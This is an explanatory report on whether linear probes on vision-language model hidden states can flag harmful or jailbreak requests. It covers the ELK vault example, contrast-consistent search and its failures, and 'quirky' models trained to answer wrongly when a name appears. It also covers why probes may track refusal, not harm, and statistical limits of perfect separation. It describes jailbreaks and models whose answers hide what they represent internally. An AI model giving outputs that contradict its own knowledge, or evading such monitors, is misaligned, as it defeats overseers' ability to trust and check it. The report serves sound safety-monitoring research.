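# Is there a linearly readable safety boundary inside vision-language models?

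## How a vision-language model combines image and text, and what a probe reads

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a circuit board, it can answer a question about which component has burnt out. Most open VLMs join an image encoder to a language model that its developers first trained on text alone. Developers also train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, but a VLM sometimes answers a request accompanied by an image that it would refuse as plain text. An input that someone deliberately alters to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak.

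Several research groups that hope to catch harmful requests have studied the numbers a VLM computes on the way to its answer. They claim that harmful and harmless inputs fall on opposite sides of one flat boundary in the layers where image and text information mix. They also claim that a simple classifier can find this boundary and so flag a harmful input before the model starts its answer.

Papers on the subject often conflate three questions: whether the model's activations contain the safety information, whether a classifier can read it reliably on new inputs, and whether the model acts on it. A yes to the first does not settle the other two.

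### From photograph to first word

In an invented example, a photograph shows the lock of a front door with a note taped above it that reads "Away until Sunday, parcels to no. 12." The question under the photograph is "How do I open this without the key?" The image is 560 by 560 pixels, and the model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists the model's dimensions.

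The first component, the vision encoder, cuts the photograph into 1,600 patches (40 rows of 40), each 14 by 14 pixels. Its 32 layers then produce a vector (a list of numbers) of length 1,280 for each patch. The layers combine information across patches, so the final vector for a patch on the keyhole also reflects the metal plate around it.

The projector, a small network, then translates the image vectors into the format of the language model. Qwen2.5-VL's projector combines each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length that the language model uses for a word. The photograph is now 400 image tokens, where a token is a unit of input that the language model handles as a single vector. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a simpler projector for LLaVA, an influential early open VLM. It multiplies the encoder's output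 Z by one trained matrix W, so that H = W·Z. They first trained W alone on image captions while the rest of the model stayed fixed, then trained W and the language model together.

The 400 image tokens then join the question's tokens in one sequence, which passes through the language model's 28 decoder layers. At each layer, every token collects information from other tokens through attention, a weighted sum whose weights the model computes afresh for each input. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After layer 28, the model converts the hidden state of the last token alone into a probability for every possible next token, and uses these probabilities to pick the first word of the answer, such as "Sorry" or "First" in the reply about the door.

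In a decoder, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. Gemma 3, Google's open model, lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that follows the image, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. When the photograph comes before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens covering the lock are therefore identical whether the person asks how to open the door or what colour it is. Anything that depends on both the picture and the question can appear only in tokens after the image. This order is a convention, though, and LLaVA's training randomly placed the image before or after the first question.

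### What "fusion layer" means

The word "fusion" comes from older systems that had one encoder for images, another for text, and a separate late-fusion encoder on top, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-Modal Representation Learning*. Most current open VLMs have no separate fusion encoder, and image and text information mix in the decoder layers of the language model. Papers still use the older terms, but not consistently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes LLaVA and Qwen-VL as "early fusion" because their image vectors join the text before the first decoder layer, whereas *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) reserves that term for models such as Chameleon and distinguishes LLaVA from them.

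LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL put image tokens in the text sequence and mix the two with ordinary self-attention. Any decoder layer could therefore be a fusion layer, and only experiments can show which ones matter. One method blocks attention from text tokens to image tokens at chosen layers and measures how far performance drops. Across seven models, *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) found sharp drops at only a few layers, nearly all within the first twenty, and reserves the term "fusion layers" for them. It also found one much later layer at which the image matters again. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) found that LLaVA processes the image and passes it to the text at the same time. In LLaVA-OneVision, it found that blocking this transfer in layers 6 to 12 did no damage, but removing the image tokens there did a great deal, because those layers were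 still processing the image by itself.

**Separate cross-attention layers.** Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence. An adapter made of cross-attention layers feeds them into an existing text model, according to Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* model card. Each cross-attention layer compares a query from each text token with the image vectors, then adds a weighted sum of those vectors to the token's hidden state. These layers occur at every fourth layer, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). The fusion layers are therefore easy to identify, but every layer after the first fusion layer also processes hidden states that contain image information. The language model's weights stayed frozen while the adapter trained, which preserved its performance on text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori,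 Dubey and colleagues, 2024). LLaVA's second training stage, by contrast, changed the language model itself.

**Image features at several decoder layers.** Like its predecessor, Qwen3-VL puts image tokens in the sequence. It also adds image features directly to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), these features come from three intermediate depths of the vision encoder and pass through separate projectors. This method is called DeepStack, after an earlier model that fed higher-resolution views of the image into several early layers.

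Image features can enter a model at layers where they have little effect on its answers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, fed conflicting versions of one photograph to the input and the later layers, with an object recoloured from red to blue in only one version, and asked the model for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the input changed 65 to 74 per cent of the answers, and recolouring at the later layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the input changed 5 per cent of the answers, and recolouring at the later layers changed 63 per cent. The balance also depends on image quality. On synthetic images with a conflicting stripe pattern, the later features switched 20 per cent of the 32B model's answers when the input image was clean and 81 per cent when it was mildly blurred. An architecture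 diagram is therefore a poor guide to which layers a safety study should examine.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a label, without changing the model. It takes the hidden state h of one token at one layer, which in Qwen2.5-VL-7B means 3,584 numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

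P(unsafe | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts both until the probabilities fit the labels of a set of example inputs as closely as possible. The probability equals one half exactly where w·h + b = 0. If h has two numbers, this equation describes a line. If h has 3,584, it describes a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. Two groups of points are linearly separable if a hyperplane can put each group on its own side. When the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the probe's hyperplane is the safety boundary, which the model itself may or may not use.

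The distance from a hidden state to the boundary is |w·h + b| / ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of the weight vector. Scaling w and b together changes the probe's probability but not this distance. For example, if h = (3, 1), w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then w·h + b = 8 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 1.6 and the probability is 0.9997. Dividing w and b by ten leaves the boundary and the distance unchanged, but the probability falls to 0.69. If the training examples are perfectly separable, the fit keeps improving as w grows, so a probability of 0.9997 may be the result of a long training run.

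There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the hidden states of the harmful examples, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract:

d = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

A new input's score is d·h, and a natural threshold is the score of the point midway between the two averages. This difference-of-means direction needs no training, but it ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages, whereas a probe can give less weight to a feature that varies a lot within both groups. The two directions are the same if both groups scatter equally in all directions, and otherwise they can differ substantially. The choice matters most with few examples, because a probe has thousands of weights and can fit them to chance patterns in the sample. This is one reason why high accuracy alone can mislead.

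Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the claim in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, and their set-up is typical. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of prompts that describe unsafe behaviour, and 100 ordinary questions from GQA, a set of questions about pictures. They generated an image to match each text and trained one probe at each layer of the model.

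Training a probe also requires choosing which token to read. Most studies choose the last input token because it is the only position that can draw on the entire image and question, and the model computes the first word of its answer from there. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the same reasons, but calls them intuitive and does not test them.

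The choice of layer matters because image information reaches the last token late. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) found that in the lower-to-middle layers, the question tokens take in a general impression of the image and then details of the regions relevant to the question. The last token takes in the result in the middle layers. A probe that reads the last token before then may be using the text alone, even if it scores well. Researchers usually train probes at all layers and compare them on examples held back from training. Liang and colleagues keep every layer whose probe passes an accuracy threshold and combine the probes' outputs. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel attention units inside a layer. Over half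 of these probes passed 80 per cent accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, a test set of harmful image-and-text requests.

A probe shows what a simple reader could extract from a model's hidden states, which can be more than the model uses. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) gives an example unrelated to safety. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B recovered where objects stood on the ground in rendered scenes, about as well as a reader with exact pixel measurements could. When the same models drew a map of the scene, the maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width. Information that a model holds but that may be missing from its output is called latent knowledge, and researchers who build safety probes hope that harmfulness is information of this kind.

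### Four meanings of "unsafe"

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels draw, and "unsafe" can record four different things. The photograph of the door separates them.

| Label | What it records | The door photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement of the input | An annotator's view of image and request together | Unsafe: the note suggests a burglary |
| The model's behaviour | Whether the model refuses or complies | Complies, which counts as safe |
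| The model's verdict | Its reply when someone asks whether the request is harmful | Unsafe |
| Harm in the answer | Whether the text that the model produced would help anyone do damage | Safe: it advises calling a locksmith |

A small change could flip a single entry. Only the fourth would change if the reply gave working instructions for picking the lock, and only the third might change if the model failed to read the note. The first is also open to dispute, because a second annotator might assume that the person lives there and is locked out.

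The labels can differ for a large share of real examples. The 2024 study of safety alignment degradation ran LLaVA 7B on VLSafe, a set of harmful requests with images, and counted unsafe responses. With the image present, 61.53 per cent of responses were unsafe, compared with 1.91 per cent for the text alone and 5.52 per cent when a caption replaced the image. Any annotator would call the requests harmful in all three conditions, so the first label hardly changes, while the fourth changes for more than half the set. Jailbreaks are designed to make the first and second labels differ, since a successful one is a harmful request that the model answers.

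The label also determines what a direction in hidden-state space represents. Subtracting the average hidden state for harmless inputs from the average for harmful inputs gives a harmfulness direction. If the same inputs are instead sorted by whether the model refused them, the subtraction gives a refusal direction, which may differ from the harmfulness direction.

Papers sometimes describe a probe's output as something other than the label it was trained on. Liang and colleagues took their labels from the source datasets, so everything from AdvBench counts as unsafe and everything from GQA as safe, which is the first meaning in the table. They then describe the probe's output as the probability that the model itself considers the input unsafe. That is closer to the third meaning, but they never prompted the model for its judgment.

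## What "eliciting latent knowledge" means and how far it applies

In interpreting their probe, Liang and colleagues assume that a model can represent a request as harmful even if its answer gives no sign of it. The general problem of recovering such information is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an imaginary vault. Most later experiments used text-only models.

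### The vault and the reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI controls its locks and machinery through sequences of actions that are often too complicated for people to follow. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

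Some action sequences would let the diamond be stolen while the footage still looked normal, because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

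The obvious way to train a reporter, using cases in which people are sure of the answer, may not produce one that answers correctly when they are not, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

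Both reporters match the labels whenever people judge correctly, so the training loss does not favor the translator. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training labels contain mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces them.

Better labels do not remove the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the wrong answer in training, but one that simulates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred, gets the right answer. The second reporter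 would still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* limits the problem to clear questions of fact. A reporter fails only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model has the information that shows it to be wrong. The problem therefore covers whether the diamond is in the room, but not what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". The paper also requires a method to work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. Later experimenters have mostly asked only what works on existing models.

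### Contrast-consistent search on one photograph

In the vault example, the labels cause the problem, so one response is to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They tested it on text models, but the same steps can be worked through for a VLM using the photograph of the locked door and invented numbers.

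The VLM processes the photograph and the question twice, once followed by "This request is harmful" and once by "This request is not harmful". CCS takes the hidden state of the last token in each case, h⁺ and h⁻, and does the same for many other images and requests.

**Normalisation.** The two hidden states differ because only one statement contains "not" and only one is true. CCS tries to remove the effect of the wording by averaging the h⁺ and h⁻ states separately across the dataset, then subtracting each average from its own group. Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, which they found inessential. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, that the door example gives h⁺ = (5, 3) and h⁻ = (−5, 0), and that the group averages are (5, 1) and (−5, 1). The normalised states are (0, 2) and (0, −1). The first number, which reflected only the wording, is now 0 in both states.

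**The probe and its loss.** One linear probe turns each normalised state into a probability that its statement is true. With weights w = (0, 1) and constant b = 0, the probabilities are p⁺ = 0.88 for "harmful" and p⁻ = 0.27 for "not harmful". Training adjusts w and b to reduce the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and for the door it is 0.022. The confidence term is small when at least one probability is close to zero, and for the door it is 0.072. A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25, while one that always outputs 0 has a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1.

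**The averaged score.** Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the request is harmful, so CCS averages them:

score = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

The loss does not fix which end of the scale means "true", so the door's score of 0.81 may not mean "harmful". Reversing the weights to (0, −1) gives a score of 0.19 and reduces the total loss from 0.095 to 0.037, because the confidence term as Burns and colleagues wrote it favours low probabilities. When they measured accuracy, they tried both readings of the scale and kept the better one, which requires a labelled test set. They also outlined a way to settle the direction without labels.

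Averaged over ten datasets and five text models, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set to split their answers evenly, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude a sixth model because its developers had trained it on most of the test datasets.

The result closest to the ELK problem came from UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt and not from the wrong answers in it. The experiment also did not involve a model that had learned to deceive. CCS requires a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing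 it.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

The case for CCS rests on the claim that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes/no property of the inputs, a probe that tracks it can achieve zero loss. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every photograph taken at night, and the reverse for every other photograph. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, although the probe has nothing to do with harm. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could compute these outputs from the hidden states.

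Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS probes learn to detect. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. In Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

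These experiments do not prove that the probes read Alice's beliefs. As the authors point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether her word matched the word at the end of the statement. Their broader objection, which does not depend on that detail, is that a capable model probably represents what many kinds of people believe, because this helps it predict text, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent under negation. For image safety, the obvious alternative to "this request is harmful" is "a content moderator would call this request harmful". A VLM trained on text about moderation could well represent both. A method that uses no human labels can therefore still learn the human simulator.

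Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, found a partial remedy. They average the two hidden states of each pair, group the pairs whose averages are similar, and normalise each group separately. Pairs that end in the same distracting word tend to fall into the same group, so the normalisation removes the word's effect. In Mistral-7B this raised the accuracy of CCS on prompts with random words from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. They acknowledge that the method does not separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing. They also failed, on three models, to reproduce another of Farquhar and colleagues' results, in which nearly half the CCS probes matched Alice's pattern of wrong answers about companies.

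Later methods go beyond probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, which has a model label a dataset, then repeatedly retrains it on parts of the data, relabels the rest and corrects logical conflicts. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched training on true labels.

Those successes may depend on convenient datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods, including CCS and probes trained on easy labelled examples, on harder datasets. None worked reliably when another feature was more prominent than truth, when nearly all the training examples belonged to one class, or when some questions had no factual answer.

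Two of their tests resemble safety monitoring. In one, 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences of computer commands in the training data were safe. The higher proportions are closer to real use, where most images that users send are harmless. In the other, the methods had to judge online comments for one kind of incivility while another was present. Most of the methods detected toxicity whichever kind the prompt specified. An unsupervised method may therefore detect blatant harm but miss harm that is less conspicuous than something else in the input.

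Negation can also mislead a probe trained on labels. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained a linear classifier to recognise safe responses from text models' hidden states just before the models answered yes or no. When they negated the question put to the model, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.480. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

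To repair the classifier, they compared hidden states for the same response under different instructions, identified the few directions in which these differed, and removed those directions from the classifier. Its AUROC under the negated question rose to 0.891, so the hidden states still contained the information even though the original classifier could no longer detect it. The repair needed no labels, although training the classifier had required them.

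### Models trained to answer wrongly

None of these experiments used a model that had learned to give false answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained a separate copy of each of eight text models on each of twelve datasets of two-answer questions, 96 copies in all. The training answers were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob's rule for addition accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

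The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that followed the model's output would fail on Bob's prompts, and one that followed the truth would continue to work. To compare methods, they measured how much of a gap in AUROC each one closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, a probe trained on labels that takes both hidden states of a contrast pair as input, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a stricter test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. It recovered 75 per cent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

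CCS recovered 54 per cent in the stricter test when trained on Alice's easy questions. Its supposed advantage is that it can also train on questions nobody can label, including Bob's hard ones, but it recovered only 15 per cent when it did so.

They also tried to detect unusual processing without reading the answer. They recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs for each new input departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could flag a suspicious input but would not identify what was wrong with it.

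These results are the best direct evidence in this report that a probe can recover the truth when the output is false. But they come from an artificial case in which a single name determines whether the model answers correctly and its errors follow simple rules. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports that probes with limited supervision generalise reasonably well, and calls them a promising approach to ELK.

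### The easy and hard cases for image safety

There is some evidence that stored information and output can differ in VLMs too. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) used pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun. The models completed sentences in line with common sense when given only text, but followed the picture when it was added. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) trained a probe to detect whether an image and its caption agreed, and in the middle layers the probe also worked for combinations of classes it had not seen. *JailBound* (2025) applies the ELK framing to VLM safety and claims that the models' internal beliefs can differ from their answers.

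Most safety probes, however, use labels that people can already supply. An annotator could sort Liang and colleagues' examples from AdvBench and GQA without help, so a probe trained on them is a reporter trained on cases where people are sure. Its accuracy on such cases would be the same whether it detected that a request is harmful or that an annotator would call it harmful, so that accuracy shows at most that the probe works where people can already judge the answer.

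A probe is still useful in the easy case. A company that wants to apply its moderators' judgement to millions of images needs only a good imitation of that judgement, so a human simulator, which predicts what the moderators would say, is enough. The success of such a product would not show that the probe has found knowledge the moderators lack.

The hard case is an image in which the model detects something the labeller misses. Suppose annotators see only a thumbnail of the door photograph. They cannot read "Away until Sunday", so they label the request safe, while the VLM reads the note in the full image. If 20 of 1,000 training images are mislabelled "safe" in this way, training favours a probe that imitates the annotators, which matches every label, over one that tracks the real situation, which disagrees with 20. Without those 20 images, both probes would fit the labels equally well,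 so training would still not favour the accurate one.

Researchers could test the hard case by writing the notes themselves and taking the test labels from what they wrote. They would train the probe on images that annotators can judge from thumbnails, then test it on images where the decisive note is legible only at full size. They would also need to ask the VLM to transcribe each note, because a probe cannot recover something the model never encoded. Even a model that reads the note may not connect it with burglary, in which case its hidden states contain the words on the note but no judgement about the request.

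ELK in its narrow form applies to only part of the safety question. "Does a note on the door show that the occupant is away?" has a factual answer, but "Is this request harmful?" also depends on whether the person asking lives there and how much risk someone is willing to accept. Canavan and colleagues' third challenge tested questions of this kind by mixing mathematics problems with political opinions. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but no method managed this reliably. Even if a perfect reporter supplied the facts about an image, people would still have to decide which requests to refuse.

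### Knowledge and decision

A probe may detect what is true or what the model is about to do. Mallen and colleagues noticed this ambiguity in their own design. On Alice's prompts the model's answer was the correct one, so a probe trained on them could learn either "what is true" or "what the model will output". On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the output.

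The later layers still contained information about the truth. When the researchers trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of about 0.86 at the final layer, almost the same as for Alice. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts could pick up the wrong signal.

Safety data can have the same flaw. If a VLM refuses every harmful request in the training set and answers every harmless one, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that the model is about to refuse. That probe would label a successful jailbreak safe, because the model is about to answer. CCS does not solve this problem, because "I will answer this request" and "I will not answer this request" negate each other just as a pair of statements about harm does. Later experiments test whether models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. To find out which one a probe detects, researchers need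 harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

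## What perfect separation proves by itself

A probe's perfect score on its training examples does not establish that it tracks anything, let alone whether it tracks harmfulness or an impending refusal. When a space has many dimensions and there are few examples, a hyperplane can split the examples according to any labels, even random ones.

### Counting the labellings

There are eight ways to label three points on a sheet of paper "safe" or "unsafe", and if the points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels in every case. Four points have sixteen labellings, and a line can separate at most fourteen of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions label one pair of opposite corners "safe" and the other pair "unsafe".

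Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out the general rule, which several mathematicians had already proved in other forms. It applies to points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

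S(N, d) = 2 × [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d)]

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the rule by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so one old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. The labellings that produce two are as numerous as the separable labellings in a space with one dimension fewer, so S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1). For the fourth point on the sheet of paper, this gives 8 + 6 = 14.

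When N is at most d + 1, the terms in the bracket add up to 2^(N−1), so S is 2^N and every labelling is separable. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so the limit is 3,585 examples. Liang and colleagues trained on 200, so a probe could fit all 2^200 (about 1.6 × 10^60) labellings of them. Algebra gives the same answer, because the probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers and must satisfy only 200 equations of the form w·h + b = ±1.

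Above the limit, the share of separable labellings falls slowly at first and then abruptly, reaching exactly one half at 2(d + 1) examples, here 7,170. Nearly every random labelling of 6,500 examples is separable, and almost none of 8,000 are. A perfect fit to 8,000 examples would therefore be evidence of a real pattern, but many safety probes train on a few hundred. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) had 450 prompts and the same 3,584 dimensions. They considered the fit to the training data uninformative and used cross-validation instead, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the examples and tests on the remaining fifth.

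Hidden states of real inputs are less scattered than the theorem assumes. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) points out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and that the number of separable labellings then depends on that structure. If all 200 hidden states lay exactly in a flat subspace of 50 dimensions, the chance that a hyperplane could separate a random labelling would be less than one in a billion, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states. But if the states stray from the subspace even slightly, each in its own direction, every labelling becomes separable again, because the probe can put huge weights on tiny differences. A training penalty on large weights discourages such fits but doesn't rule them out. The practical check is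 to shuffle the labels and see whether the same training procedure still fits them.

Cover also worked out how much a perfect fit reveals about a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two error-free hyperplanes can put it on opposite sides. With 200 examples in 3,584 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so its side depends on which hyperplane training happens to produce. If the labels are random, a tenth of new points are still ambiguous at eleven examples per dimension, or about 39,000 examples here. Cover's analysis leaves out the tendency of real categories to cluster, without which a probe trained on 200 examples could not generalise at all.

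### Two hundred fresh examples

A probe that has only memorised random labels gets about half of new examples right. High accuracy on examples held out of training therefore rules out memorisation.

Suppose a probe makes no mistakes on 200 fresh examples. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0149. At 95 per cent confidence, the error rate is therefore below about 1.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of examples gives approximately the same bound, but is less accurate for small samples. For 20 examples without a mistake, it gives 15 per cent, while the exact bound is about 14 per cent.

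The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. Two hundred requests pasted into the same three jailbreak templates provide much less evidence than two hundred unrelated ones, especially if the templates also appear in the training set. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the probe. If a researcher trains a probe at each of 28 layers and reports the best held-out score, that score is probably inflated by luck. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer and threshold on a separate set of 100 requests from each source dataset before the final test.

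Even then, the 1.5 per cent bound covers only inputs from the same source as the test examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98 per cent accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets.

### What else differs between harmful and harmless examples

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) states a common inference, that if a linear probe predicts a feature accurately, the hidden states encode that feature linearly. The paper tested its probes on held-out prompts, so memorisation is not the problem. But accurate prediction shows only that the hidden states encode something that correlates with the label, and in many safety datasets many properties do. Such properties are called confounds.

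Liang and colleagues took all their unsafe examples from AdvBench and all their safe ones from GQA, a dataset of questions about pictures. A probe that only distinguished questions about pictures from other text could therefore score perfectly on both the training examples and new examples from the same two datasets. But it would label the door photograph safe, because "How do I open this without the key?" is a question about a picture.

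Images add further confounds. If the harmful examples contain screenshots of text and the harmless ones contain holiday photographs, a probe may learn to detect screenshots. Liang and colleagues generated the images for both groups, which removes the difference between generated pictures and photographs, but the groups still differ in subject.

Researchers can measure some confounds directly. Balani and Panda built a classifier that used only prompt length. It separated AdvBench from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, with an AUROC of 0.688. On XSTest, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests worded alike, its AUROC was 0.534, close to chance. Length is only one surface feature, so 0.688 understates how much a probe could gain from all of them.

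Another check is to test whether the probe separates two sets of harmless examples. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did this for two probes on a text model. The early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, so it mostly detected topic. The middle-layer probe scored 0.933 on harm and 0.792 on the two harmless collections, so it detected harm but was also sensitive to where a prompt came from.

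### What each remedy rules out

The simplest control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If training accuracy stays at 100 per cent, the probe has enough capacity to fit noise. Accuracy on held-out data should fall to chance, and a higher score means that information has leaked between the training and held-out sets. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied small models trained on toy tasks, control probes for one task scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored almost 100.

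**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a stricter version. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

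selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's 0.1-point gain on the real task means little, since it could memorise almost all of the control task. The linear probe is more selective, but 71.2 per cent is still a lot of memorisation for a method that many researchers regard as simple.

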